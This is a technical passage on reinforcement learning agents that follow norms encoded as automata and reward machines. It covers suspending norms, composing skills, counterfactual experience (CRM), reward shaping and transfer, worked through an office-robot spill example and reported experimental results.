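PPO came close to the best possible compromise, eating one ghost per game. DQN had learned the vegan norm almost perfectly when it was the only norm, but with both norms it missed the "hungry" deadline in about 40% of games and lost most of them. The training runs and penalties also differed between sets of norms, so the drop in performance isn't due to the extra norm alone.

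One-hot codes also hinder transfer because they identify an automaton state without describing it, so a new norm adds inputs that the network has never seen. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each state by features of the formulas it stands for. Equivalent states of different automata then get identical descriptions, which lets a policy generalise to new specifications, as the benchmark suite *Jaxolotl* (2026) explains. Abate and colleagues also compute states as the agent reaches them, and built only a fraction of each automaton in their experiments. *ARM-FM* (2025) attaches numerical encodings of plain-language descriptions to the states of reward machines for a similar purpose. If "a report is pending" had the same description in every building and task, a network might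 recognise it in a new combination. However, both methods target tasks, and neither keeps a norm in a separate automaton with its own penalty.

### Switching a norm off and on

An agent that has learned a single Q-function for the summed reward cannot drop one norm from it, because the penalties are mixed in with everything else. The ordered normative restraining bolts that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2025 keep them apart with the separate Q-functions mentioned earlier, Q_T for the task reward and Qᵢ for each norm i. ("Ordered" refers to a ranking of the norms, from which an algorithm computes the penalties.) If a step violates norm i, the update for Qᵢ uses a reward of −1, and otherwise it uses 0. At time t the agent picks the action with the highest value of

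Q_T(s, a) + f₁(t) w₁ Q₁(s, a) + … + fₙ(t) wₙ Qₙ(s, a)

where wᵢ is the penalty weight and fᵢ(t) is 1 while norm i is in force and 0 while it is suspended. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary for a general audience, they count this as an advance on their earlier bolts, which required retraining whenever the norms changed.

They tested it in the Travelling Merchant environment, the source of the merchant examples so far. The environment is a grid map with the merchant's home on one side and the market on the other. The merchant loses points for unloading goods anywhere but the market. When bandits attack in a dangerous area, the merchant can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in these experiments. The labels record the type of cell, whether bandits are attacking, whether the sun has set, and what the merchant is carrying.

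In this environment, one norm can change the effect of another. The merchant that circled near its home had to obey only the ban on dangerous areas. When Neufeld and colleagues added a higher-ranked duty to reach the market before sunset, the merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid but stayed out of a second one.

Neufeld and colleagues also test a norm change within one environment and one task. They reuse the ban on extracting wood, now with a weight of 88.1, and the permission to extract it when carrying none, which now takes effect only at step 15. The trained merchant passed the first tree without cutting it, cut wood from the second once the permission was active, and obeyed the ban from then on. Neufeld and colleagues report the merchant's route but do not compare it with that of an agent trained afresh after the change.

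Such a comparison would matter because all of these Q-functions describe the same policy, which the agent learned with a particular set of norms in force. Q_T(s, a) is the task reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows that policy. Switching off a norm changes the choice at each step, but the values are still calculated as if the agent will obey the norm afterwards.

For example, suppose the office robot is in a room with an unreported spill and earns 1 for leaving by either of two doors. The near door is two moves away and has no intercom. The far door is four moves away in the opposite direction and has one. As before, γ is 0.9 and w is 2. With the norm in force, the robot should walk to the far door, report and leave. It collects its reward on the sixth step, so this plan is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Leaving by the near door without a report is worth 0.81 × (1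 − 2) = −0.81.

If the norm is now suspended, the best plan is to leave by the near door, which is worth 0.81. But the robot's task values give a step towards the near door only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, because under the old policy the robot would then turn round and go to the intercom. They give a step towards the far door 0.59, so the robot goes there. At the far door, leaving immediately is worth 1 and reporting first is worth 0.9, so the robot skips the report.

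| | Value to the robot |
|---|---|
| Norm in force | 0.59 |
| Norm switched off, no further learning | 0.66 |
| Norm switched off, policy learned afresh | 0.81 |

So switching off a norm does not by itself give the best policy for the remaining rewards. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, guarantees only that if the Q-values are exact, the agent's total under the new rewards will be at least as high as if it had kept its old policy. The agent might achieve this by violating one of the remaining norms more often. Neufeld and colleagues accept that the remaining penalties may need recalculating after a suspension, although the part that takes the most computation need not be repeated. New penalties would not correct the robot's route in this example, since the spill norm was its only norm. Restoring a suspended norm is simpler, because the agent returns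 to exactly its old policy if it has learned nothing in the meantime.

Learning each norm's values separately, under the policy that is best for that norm, and then adding them to a task's values does not avoid the problem. For example, the safest policy under the spill norm alone is never to leave the room. Under that policy, leaving without a report has a value of −1 and every other action has a value of 0. At the near door, the task values are 1 for leaving and 0.9 for waiting one step and then leaving. With a weight of 2 on the norm, the sums are −1 for leaving and 0.9 for waiting, so the robot waits. The sums are the same at the next step, so it waits forever. The task values are calculated for a policy under which the robot leaves and the norm values for one under which it stays, and no single policy does both. A Q-function that counts only violations therefore still depends on a policy,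 and cannot simply be moved from one task to another.

### Composing learned skills

The methods described so far combine rewards, and the agent has to learn a new policy for each combination of task and norms. Other researchers try to combine learned behaviour, so that an agent can follow a new specification without further training ("zero-shot"). Their specifications usually put the task and its prohibitions into a single formula, such as "fetch coffee and never break a decoration".

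Goals are easier to combine than prohibitions. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has learned to go to a button, a cylinder and a blue region. It must now visit a button and then a cylinder without entering a blue region. The robot can already reach both targets, but it will go through any blue region on its usual path, because knowing how to reach a blue region doesn't help it avoid one on the way to something else.

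One solution is to prepare the agent for prohibitions during training. A designer declares certain events as constraints, and the agent's state records whether it has broken any of them. The agent learns a value function, or skill primitive, for achieving each event and each constraint. It can combine these without further training by taking the minimum of two values for "and", the maximum for "or", and reversing the scale for "not". For a new task, a planner works out which transition of the reward machine to aim for and which ones lead to failure. The agent then builds a skill that pursues the first while avoiding the others.

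In the office gridworld, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained 11 primitives for 100,000 steps with a single constraint, on breaking decorations. They then reused the primitives for four tasks, including delivering coffee and patrolling rooms, all of which forbade breaking decorations. The agent performed close to the optimum without further training, while ordinary Q-learning failed completely on the hardest task in 400,000 steps. The experiment comes close to reusing one norm across several tasks, but the prohibition was part of each task's formula, and the results are average returns, not counts of broken decorations.

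The combined skills provably satisfy the specification, provided that actions have predictable effects and the agent can bring about every required combination of events from any state. The resulting behaviour may not be optimal for the whole task. When neural networks learned the primitives in a different environment, small errors accumulated and the agent sometimes failed on the tasks with the most difficult constraints.

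The choice of constraints limits which norms the agent can follow later. The spill robot would need *leave* as a constraint to learn how to reach the intercom without going through a door. A designer who had declared only decorations as constraints would have to train the agent further to add the spill norm. Declaring every event as a constraint would avoid this, but each one can double the number of states the agent must learn about, which brings back the growth of the product MDP.

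*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) also combines learned values, but uses them to guide training on each new task. The agent learns two value functions for each event, one for making it true and one for making it false. To estimate how promising a situation is, the agent scores each arrow out of the current reward machine state by combining how close it is to triggering that arrow with the reward that would follow, then takes the highest score. An arrow with a penalty never has the highest score while another arrow leads to a reward, so the estimate does not fall when the agent nears something forbidden.

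The agent can still learn the prohibition from the penalty itself. In one task, it had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. It reached the maximum average return of 1.00, compared with 0.23 without the extra guidance. The prohibition held in the new task because the agent trained on a reward machine that penalised violations. The combined values helped it learn faster, but mainly by guiding it towards its goals.

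Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, build avoidance into every skill. During training, their agent repeatedly gets one event to reach and a set of events to avoid, and it treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of trading it off against reward. For a new formula, it uses the automaton to find the next event to reach and the events to avoid. Where similar sensors detect all the forbidden events, the method merges their readings into one, such as the distance to the nearest forbidden region, so adding another prohibition doesn't change the size of the network's input.

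Guo and colleagues tested formulas that combined repeated goals with a region the agent must never enter. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent entered that region.

| Method | Violation rate, letter grid | Violation rate, robot with distance sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| DeepLTL | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.40 |

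DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL are earlier zero-shot methods that train agents without an explicit safety constraint. Agents trained with all three methods could pursue new combinations of goals, but those trained with the earlier two broke the prohibition in up to 40% of runs. An agent can therefore still obey a prohibition when it is combined with new goals, and does so much more reliably if it was trained with avoidance as a constraint.

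Conditional norms can also lead an agent to seek out the events that trigger them. Guo and colleagues count an event as something to reach if it moves the automaton to a different state from which the formula can still come true. If a robot has a duty to report spills, a spill would qualify, because it moves the automaton from "no duty" to "duty pending" and the robot can still report it and finish its task. The agent chooses its next event partly by how easily it can reach it, so the robot could head for a nearby spill instead of a distant parcel. A designer would have to mark such triggers as events that the agent should respond to but not pursue.

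More recent work suggests that prohibitions remain a weak point. *SpecRLBench* (2026) compared several of these methods and found that success rates fell and violation rates rose when the formulas differed from those in training. Some of the methods rely on a safety threshold, and the right threshold may vary between formulas. *SpecMAGIC* (2026), which extends zero-shot composition to teams of agents, leaves better handling of safety constraints to future work.

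Combining the norm and the task in one formula has the same drawback as combining a norm with its contrary-to-duty obligation, because a single violation makes the whole formula false. Once the robot has left a spill unreported, the automaton has no next event for the robot to reach, so the robot has no incentive even to deliver the parcel. With separate machines, the robot loses 2 points and continues the delivery.

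## Sharing experience across automaton states

Pairing a norm automaton with a task multiplies the states the agent has to learn about, and ordinary Q-learning updates only one table entry per step. An office robot could leave a thousand clean rooms and learn nothing about leaving a room with an unreported spill, although the norm automaton already specifies the penalty for doing so. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), uses this information to train the agent on one example per automaton state after every real step.

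### One real step, one example per state

Suppose the agent takes action a in environment state s and reaches s′, and the labelling function returns the events ℓ = L(s, a, s′). For a simple reward machine with states U, CRM produces the set

{ ⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, ℓ), s′, δᵤ(ū, ℓ)⟩ : ū ∈ U }

Each element gives the reward and the next machine state that would have followed if the machine had been in state ū. The element where ū equals the machine's actual state u describes what really happened, and the others are synthetic.

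With a table of Q-values, the agent repeats these steps:

1. In ⟨s, u⟩, choose an action a, usually the one with the highest value but sometimes a random one.
2. Take the action, observe s′ and compute ℓ.
3. For every machine state ū, compute the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, ℓ) and the next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, ℓ).
4. Update every corresponding entry: Q(s, ū, a) ← Q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, ū′, a′) − Q(s, ū, a) ]. Omit the term with γ if s′ or ū′ is terminal.
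5. Continue from s′ and the machine's real next state.

Only steps 3 and 4 differ from ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, and they add two lines to the code.

The office robot is at the door, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a table of zeros. Leaving earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The penalty for leaving a spill unreported is now 10. The robot leaves a clean room once. The task reward comes from the environment, so the robot adds it to both examples.

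| Machine state | Real or synthetic | Norm output | Total reward | New value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, no duty pending | real | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| q1, report pending | synthetic | −10 | −9 | −4.5 |

After one harmless exit, the robot has learned that leaving with a report pending is penalized. With ordinary Q-learning, the second row would still contain a 0, and the robot would have to break the norm to change it.

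The robot can learn the remedy in the same way. Say it later presses the intercom by the door when there is nothing to report. This does nothing in q0, but from q1 it would have led back to q0, where leaving is currently worth 0.5. The synthetic example raises the value of reporting from q1 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. When the first real spill happens, the robot values reporting at 0.225 and leaving at −4.5, so it reports. It may still break the norm through a random exploratory action, but it no longer needs to break the norm to learn.

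All of this assumes that the robot can't see the spill from the door. If its camera shows the floor, "door, clean floor" and "door, spill in view" are different environment states. CRM never shares experience between environment states, so the robot learns nothing about leaving a wet room from leaving a clean one. It then has to leave a room with a spill in view at least once, but it can do so after reporting, when the machine is back in q0. CRM also uses that compliant exit to train the entry for leaving with the report still pending.

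CRM works only with methods that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, because what the agent did in q0 may not be what it would have done in q1. These methods include Q-learning and its neural-network counterparts, DQN for discrete actions and DDPG for continuous ones. PPO, which handled the two conflicting Pac-Man norms much better than DQN, learns from the current policy's actions and can't directly use the examples CRM generates.

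### Why the synthetic examples are valid

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning requires the samples for each state and action to follow the true transition probabilities. In the product MDP, these are p(s′ | s, a) regardless of the machine state, so a step the robot observed in q0 is an equally good sample for q1.

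The other conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) lists them in a proof for machines that read the environment state directly and need no labelling function. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rates must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A constant rate of 0.5 does not meet the learning-rate condition, so the values keep fluctuating when outcomes are random.

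Sharing experience across automaton states works only if the machine state doesn't affect the environment. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that when the agent takes action a in state s, the next state depends only on p(s′ | s, a), regardless of the current machine state. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) also requires that the actions available to the agent depend only on the environment state. Suppose a building's doors stay locked while a report is pending (q1), and the robot can't sense the lock. Each time the robot tries a locked door in q1, CRM also lowers the value of leaving in q0, when the door would have opened.

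CRM requires that the environment state alone be enough to predict what happens next. This is a stronger requirement than the one De Giacomo and colleagues needed for restraining bolts, where the automaton state can also help with the prediction.

### How norms can break the assumption

A reward machine is only a bookkeeping device, so it may seem obvious that it can't affect the environment. But its state can still carry information about the environment that the agent's own state leaves out. Let h stand for whatever is left out. The probability of the next state, given the machine state u, is

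P(s′ | s, u, a) = Σₕ P(h | s, u) p(s′ | s, h, a)

If u is informative about h, this probability differs between machine states, so a step observed in one state is a biased sample for another.

Norms make such correlations likely because people react to violations. With the duty of late reporting added to the example, the machine state "overdue" means that the robot has left a spill behind and still owes a report. A colleague who finds the spill mops it up, and in 80% of cases her bucket blocks the corridor round the corner, where the robot can't see it. Taking the corridor is worth 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and the episode ends either way. A detour is always worth 0.6. When nothing is overdue, the corridor is always clear. Any penalty for the overdue report is the same on both routes, so it can be ignored.

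The robot should take the corridor when nothing is overdue, because the corridor is then worth 1, and the detour otherwise, because the corridor is then worth only 0.2. Ordinary Q-learning on the product would learn this because it keeps separate averages for the two machine states. CRM uses every crossing to update both entries, so both approach the same average. If 90% of the crossings happen with nothing overdue, that average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the robot takes the corridor every time, however long it trains. If most crossings happened with a report overdue, the average could fall below the detour's value of 0.6, and the robot would take the detour even when nothing was overdue.

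The same thing can happen when nobody has broken a norm. For example, the warning light must stay on until the cleaner arrives. Cleaners tend to come when there is something to clean, so an arrival is far more likely while the duty is in force. If the robot's state doesn't show that someone has called a cleaner, CRM trains the "duty in force" entries on many steps from ordinary days, when cleaners rarely come, and the robot learns values as though the duty would last much longer than it does. Any norm whose deadline tends to follow its trigger has this problem unless the agent can observe the link between them.

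The best remedy is to add the missing information to the agent's state, with a sensor for the bucket or a flag that indicates a cleaner is coming. Another is to share experience among fewer automaton states. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) studies environments in which the automaton state affects the transition probabilities, and it allows a step to update only the automaton states that have the same probabilities as the current one. All rejecting states in that setting share one set of probabilities, so a step from any of them trains them all, while a step from the accepting state trains only that state. The algorithm omits counterfactual updates by default. The spill robot could similarly share experience among the states in which nothing is overdue and learn about "overdue" separately. Its designer would have to know in advance, or test,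 which states have the same transition probabilities.

This kind of bias is different from the waste that occurs when CRM trains on pairs that never occur, such as a report pending in a building that has no spills. With a table, training on impossible pairs only wastes computation. A possible step from a pair that can occur always leads to another pair that can occur, so the values the agent uses never depend on the impossible ones. The effect on a neural network is less clear, because all pairs share its weights and the impossible examples take up some of its capacity. Even so, those examples would still be correct for the pairs they describe, whereas the examples about the corridor are wrong about a situation the agent does encounter.

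### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on tasks, some of which included prohibitions. They compared it with ordinary learning on the product MDP and with a hierarchical method of their own, measuring average reward per step.

The office gridworld is the closest of these tests to a shared norm, because all four of its tasks forbade breaking decorations. The tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations. The agent switched to the next task after each episode, and CRM generated examples for every state of every task's machine. So when the agent stepped on a decoration during the coffee task, it also learned that doing so ends the mail task with no reward. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and did far better than ordinary Q-learning. Its advantage was smaller in another 60 runs with only the hardest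 task, delivering both coffee and mail.

These results show the benefit of sharing experience among tasks that the agent learns at the same time. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not hold out a task to test the agent on later, and they did not count broken decorations, so we can't tell from the office results how much of the gain came from the prohibition and how much from learning the way to the coffee machine.

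The Minecraft-like grid had ten tasks, such as making a bridge from wood and iron, on ten random maps with six runs each. Rewards were rarer here, and ordinary Q-learning made so little progress that Toro Icarte and colleagues call its use "hopeless". The gap between Q-learning and CRM was much larger than in the office environment.

In water world, the agent is a ball that must touch other moving balls in a prescribed order of colours. Positions and speeds are continuous, so all the methods used neural networks. Two of the ten tasks also forbade touching any ball out of turn. When one network learned all ten tasks, CRM did better than the other methods over ten maps with two runs each. It also reached better policies than they did when the agent trained only on touching red, green and blue in strict order.

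The last two experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, with 20 runs per task. In the first task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it averaged 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with the hierarchical method. The standard algorithm, DDPG, was no better than random even after 30 million steps. CRM helped because a robot that overshoots on its way to one point gains experience that is useful for the way back.

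Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to be hard for CRM. The robot had to pass five markers in a row and earned a reward only at the last, and the machine was a chain of six states. CRM changes the machine state in an example but not the place where the step happened, so if the robot never reaches the last marker, the synthetic examples don't include the final reward either. In some runs with CRM, the robot learned to reach the end in 120 steps, but the results were unreliable. With the hierarchical method, it reached the end in under 90 steps.

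To learn a norm from synthetic examples, the agent must have taken the relevant step at least once, in any machine state. A robot that has never pressed the intercom learns nothing about reporting from synthetic examples, however many it receives.

### The cost in computation

CRM saves interaction with the environment by doing more computation per step. These are average running times from the same experiments:

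| Experiment | Ordinary learning on the product | CRM | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
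| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, back and forth | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

CRM requires more computation as the number of machine states grows, and in the multitask runs it covers the states of all the tasks. The agent can make CRM's updates in parallel, so better hardware narrows the gap in running time.

Running several norms in parallel is a bigger problem, because CRM then needs an example for every combination of their states. Ten three-state automata would require 59,049 examples after each step. The agent could instead use a random handful, which would not bias the values as long as it chose them before seeing the outcome of the step. If it kept only the examples in which the step was a violation, the values would reflect only bad outcomes.

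### QRM and the hierarchical method

CRM grew out of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. When Q-values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that receives the machine state as an input. The two performed about equally well in water world, where CRM used three layers of 1,024 units and each of QRM's networks had six layers of 64.

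Adding a two-state norm would double the number of networks in QRM, while CRM's single network would need only a few more inputs.

In the hierarchical method, HRM, the agent learns a separate policy, called an option, for triggering each transition in the reward machine. A higher-level policy chooses among the options. Each option receives a bonus for reaching its target state, and the agent trains all of them at once from the same experience, as in CRM.

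HRM usually learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. This is because each option is trained to finish its own part of the task as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. In the office, an agent trained with HRM goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another is closer to the final destination. In HalfCheetah, the robot trained with HRM reached each point at full speed and took several steps to turn round, whereas the one trained with CRM slowed down beforehand. A robot with a spill to report would likewise go to the nearest intercom, even if there was another on its way.

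HRM also suits norm automata less well than task automata. Training an option for the arrow from q0 to q1 would teach the robot to cause spills, much as Guo and colleagues' method could send it towards them. The robot does nearly all its useful work while the machine stays in q0, but Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for staying in the same state because no optimal policy in their domains needed one. For the spill norm, a designer would have to keep that option for q0 and remove the one for reaching q1.

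### Rare goals, clocks and counters

Work since 2023 has tried to extend CRM in several directions, so far with automata that encode tasks.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) address CRM's difficulty with the chain of markers in *Do It for HER*. They combine CRM with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. After each attempt, the agent makes a copy of it for every automaton state, then applies hindsight to all the copies. They tested the combination on a simulated car in an empty parking lot, with four tasks and 20 runs each. CRM alone worked well with larger automata but helped little when the goal was hard to find. The combination performed best or close to best on every task, and it was the only method that learned a successful policy on one of the hardest.

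Hindsight rewards the agent for reaching a state and ignores what happened on the way, so an attempt in which the robot left a spill behind would count as a success at reaching the corridor. The designer would have to add the norm penalty back into each rewritten example.

Many norms have time limits, such as reporting a spill within ten steps. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines and lets the agent choose how long to wait before each action. Its synthetic examples vary the clock readings and waiting times as well as the machine state. A ten-step limit needs 12 clock readings, from 0 to 10 and "more than 10", so a two-state machine with one clock has 24 combinations of state and reading, and three such norms together have 13,824. To limit the number of combinations, Roy and colleagues use only clock readings close to the real one, usually less than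 5 away, and only waiting times that would allow a transition in the machine. In their tests, including one where a taxi had a deadline for picking up its passenger, the synthetic examples consistently led to higher returns.

Varying the waiting time requires the further assumption, built into their model, that the probability of the next environment state depends on the action but not on how long the agent waited first. The assumption is reasonable for a taxi on an otherwise empty grid. But in an office with people walking about, a robot that waits five steps at a door may find someone standing in it, and an example made from a step without a wait would then be wrong.

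Finite reward machines also can't count without limit, so they can't express a rule requiring one report per spill. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters, which could go up by one for each spill and down by one for each report, and adapts counterfactual learning to these machines. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stack instead and leaves counterfactual experience to future work.

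### Reusing recorded steps

CRM could allow a form of transfer that the original experiments did not test. A recorded step (s, a, s′) contains no reward or automaton state, so it is not specific to any task or norm. When the task or norm changes but the environment stays the same, the agent can run its old steps through the new machine and learn from the results before it acts.

Suppose the robot has carried mail for a year with no norm about spills, and has kept a record of its steps. The building manager then introduces the spill norm with a penalty of 10. Replaying ten recorded exits from one door, with α = 0.5, brings the value of leaving with a report pending to about −8.99, close to its true value of −9. The robot learns this before the norm takes effect and without violating it. The same method works if the penalty changes or the robot switches to emptying bins, as long as the records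 are detailed enough to work out which events occurred. By contrast, Krug and Neider's algorithm for inferring machines starts again with fresh Q-tables whenever it revises the machine.

The records cover only what the robot has done, so they won't help it find the rubbish chute if the mail round never went near there. The robot also needs the new machine before it can replay anything. CRM does not produce a policy that works for machines it has never trained on. Hindsight replay can generalise to new goals, which Toro Icarte and colleagues count as an advantage over CRM.

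Recorded steps go out of date when the environment changes. Suppose the intercom by the door breaks, so a robot with a report pending should take the ten-step detour from the running example, which is worth about 0.35 with γ = 0.9. Its records still contain steps in which pressing the button by the door sent a report, and each of these steps gives pressing the button a value of 0.9.

Let f be the share of outdated steps among the examples for pressing that button. In the remaining examples, nothing happens and the robot is still at the door. If pressing still looks like the best option, its value Q satisfies

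Q = 0.9 [ f × 1 + (1 − f) Q ]

With f = 0.1, this gives Q ≈ 0.47, which is more than 0.35, so the robot stays at the door pressing the button, even though nine out of ten examples show that the button does nothing. The robot takes the detour only when f drops below about 0.06.

CRM copies old and new steps alike, so it does not change this share, but each outdated step now produces a wrong example for every automaton state. If the robot discards its oldest records as it adds new ones, records of its failed presses will eventually replace the outdated steps. If it keeps every record permanently, recovery could take a very long time. Deleting the old intercom steps would fix the problem immediately, but someone would first have to notice that the intercom had changed.

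## Reusing learned values and policies through the automaton

Replaying old records saves the robot from repeating its experience, but the robot still has to learn new Q-values from them. Carrying over the values or the policy would save more, but both refer to places in the old building. An entry for turning left at the third door is useless under a different floor plan. The automaton state "a report is pending" means the same in any building, so several methods attach learned knowledge to the automaton's states and arrows and look it up there in the new environment.

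In all the transfer experiments below, the automaton encoded a task rather than a norm. The results concern reward and learning speed, not norm violations.

### Values computed from the machine alone

One method needs no source environment at all. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat a simple reward machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose which events occur. They compute a value for each machine state by repeating this update until the values settle:

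v(u) ← max over ℓ of [ δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, ℓ)) ]

The result is the most discounted reward the agent could get from u if every arrow took one step. These values then feed into potential-based reward shaping, which adjusts the reward for each step with a function Φ, called the potential:

r′ = r + γ Φ(u′) − Φ(u)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this adjustment does not change which policies are optimal. The agent gets more frequent feedback and, ideally, learns faster.

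Toro Icarte and colleagues set Φ(u) = −v(u), while Azran and colleagues use the same values with a positive sign. Both choices preserve the optimal policies, but they treat prohibitions very differently. Take the coffee machine from the office gridworld, with γ = 0.9. The agent is in u₀ before it has coffee and in u₁ afterwards. The values are 0.9 for u₀, 1 for u₁ and 0 once the episode has ended. The shaped rewards follow from the formula:

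| Step | Original reward | Shaped, Φ = −v | Shaped, Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, nothing happens | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| u₀, picks up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₀, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| u₁, nothing happens | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| u₁, breaks a decoration | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| u₁, delivers coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the negative sign, the agent receives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which the task forbids. The optimal policy stays the same because the adjustments cancel out over an episode, so the total is always the original return plus 0.9. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9 in total, and so does one that wanders forever. An agent that delivers the coffee on its tenth step gets 0.9 + 0.9⁹, or about 1.29.

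An untrained agent doesn't know this. It starts from a table of zeros and finds that breaking a decoration earns ten times as much as an ordinary step, so it may break many decorations before it learns to deliver coffee. The theorem covers the agent's final policy, not its behavior while learning. For a norm, the positive sign looks much safer.

However, the sign makes no difference for a pure norm machine. The spill machine outputs 0 or −w, so neither state can have a value above 0. From either state, some sequence of events avoids the penalty forever, so neither value is below 0. Both values are therefore 0, so the potential is 0 everywhere and shaping leaves the reward unchanged. The same argument applies to any machine that contains only avoidable penalties, so automated shaping gives the agent no guidance about such norms.

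A deadline outside the robot's control doesn't help either. If the robot must make its late report before the shift ends, the calculated value is still 0, because the calculation treats events as the robot's choices, and the robot can choose for the shift never to end.

A designer can set the potential by hand instead. If Φ is 0 in q0 and −0.5 in q1, the robot loses 0.45 when a spill occurs and gets 0.5 as soon as it reports it. If it knocks over a cup and reports it on the next step, the total is −0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so it gains nothing by making a mess. A plain bonus of 0.5 per report would give it 0.45 for every cup it knocked over and reported in this way.

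### Advice on the next transition

Azran and colleagues use the same calculation to advise the agent. Their method, contextual pre-planning (C-PREP), assumes that someone supplies a reward machine for every task and that all the machines use the same set of events. It works as follows:

1. Build the machine for the current task and compute the value of each of its states.
2. At each step, find the events that would trigger the best arrow out of the current machine state. If several arrows are equally good, pick one at random.
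3. Give the agent those events as an extra input, together with the shaped reward.

The policy network carries over to the target task. It has learned to bring about particular events when advised to, and in the new task it receives the same kind of advice in a different order.

The experiments used 6 by 6 grids in which the agent had to reach one destination, visit several, deliver passengers, or visit destinations in a fixed order. The source and target tasks differed in the locations of passengers and destinations, in the walls, or in the required order. A DQN agent trained for four million steps on the source tasks and another four million on the target tasks. The experiments typically used 100 source and 200 target tasks when locations changed, and 250 and 500 when walls changed. Azran and colleagues repeated each session five times.

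All agents in the table received a full description of the task. "Initial return" is the return in the target before any training there, and completing the task gives a reward of 1. The transfer ratio is Taylor and Stone's, so a negative number indicates negative transfer.

| What changed | Measure | Description only | With shaped reward | With shaped reward and latest events | With C-PREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
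| Passenger task, locations | Initial return | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| | Transfer ratio | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Passenger task, walls | Initial return | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| | Transfer ratio | −0.94 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Ordered task, order | Initial return | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| | Transfer ratio | 0.00 | 2.04 | −0.87 | 0.69 |

C-PREP with a full description was the only method with a positive transfer ratio on every task, but some of the ratios are small. The 0.06 for the passenger task with new walls has a standard deviation of 0.19, so there may be no benefit on that task. The 2.04 in the last row means little because the ratio divides by the score of the agents that learned from scratch, which was close to 0.

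In the ordered task, agents did better still with C-PREP's advice and no description of the task, starting with a return of 0.75. Each machine there specified the whole order, so the description added nothing the agents needed. In the other tasks, the machines divided the map into coarse sectors and many tasks shared the same machine, so the machines lacked information the agents needed. Agents with the advice alone reached at most half the performance level of agents that also had the description.

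Azran and colleagues also report negative transfer when they replaced the task description with an arbitrary identification number. In 60% of these runs, training from scratch would have been better. C-PREP reduced the negative transfer but did not eliminate it. On the passenger task with new locations, it raised the transfer ratio from −1.00 to −0.33. They attribute the problem to severe overfitting. An agent that has learned to associate number 17 with a particular route cannot use that association to work out what number 240 requires.

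C-PREP would need a change before it could handle norms. In the spill machine, every arrow without a penalty is equally good, including the arrow for a spill, so a random choice among the best arrows could result in advice to cause a spill. Adding a delivery task would not solve this, since "deliver" and "deliver and spill" would earn the same reward and lead to states of equal value. The designer would have to exclude events that trigger duties from the advice, as with Guo and colleagues' method and the hierarchical method.

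### A separate policy for each automaton state

An automaton can also index policies. In *FORM*, Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy for each automaton state, so a new environment requires retraining only the policies that no longer fit. FORM stands for first-order reward machine, whose arrows can carry conditions with "all" and "some", such as "the agent has visited all yellow checkpoints". An ordinary reward machine has to name each checkpoint.

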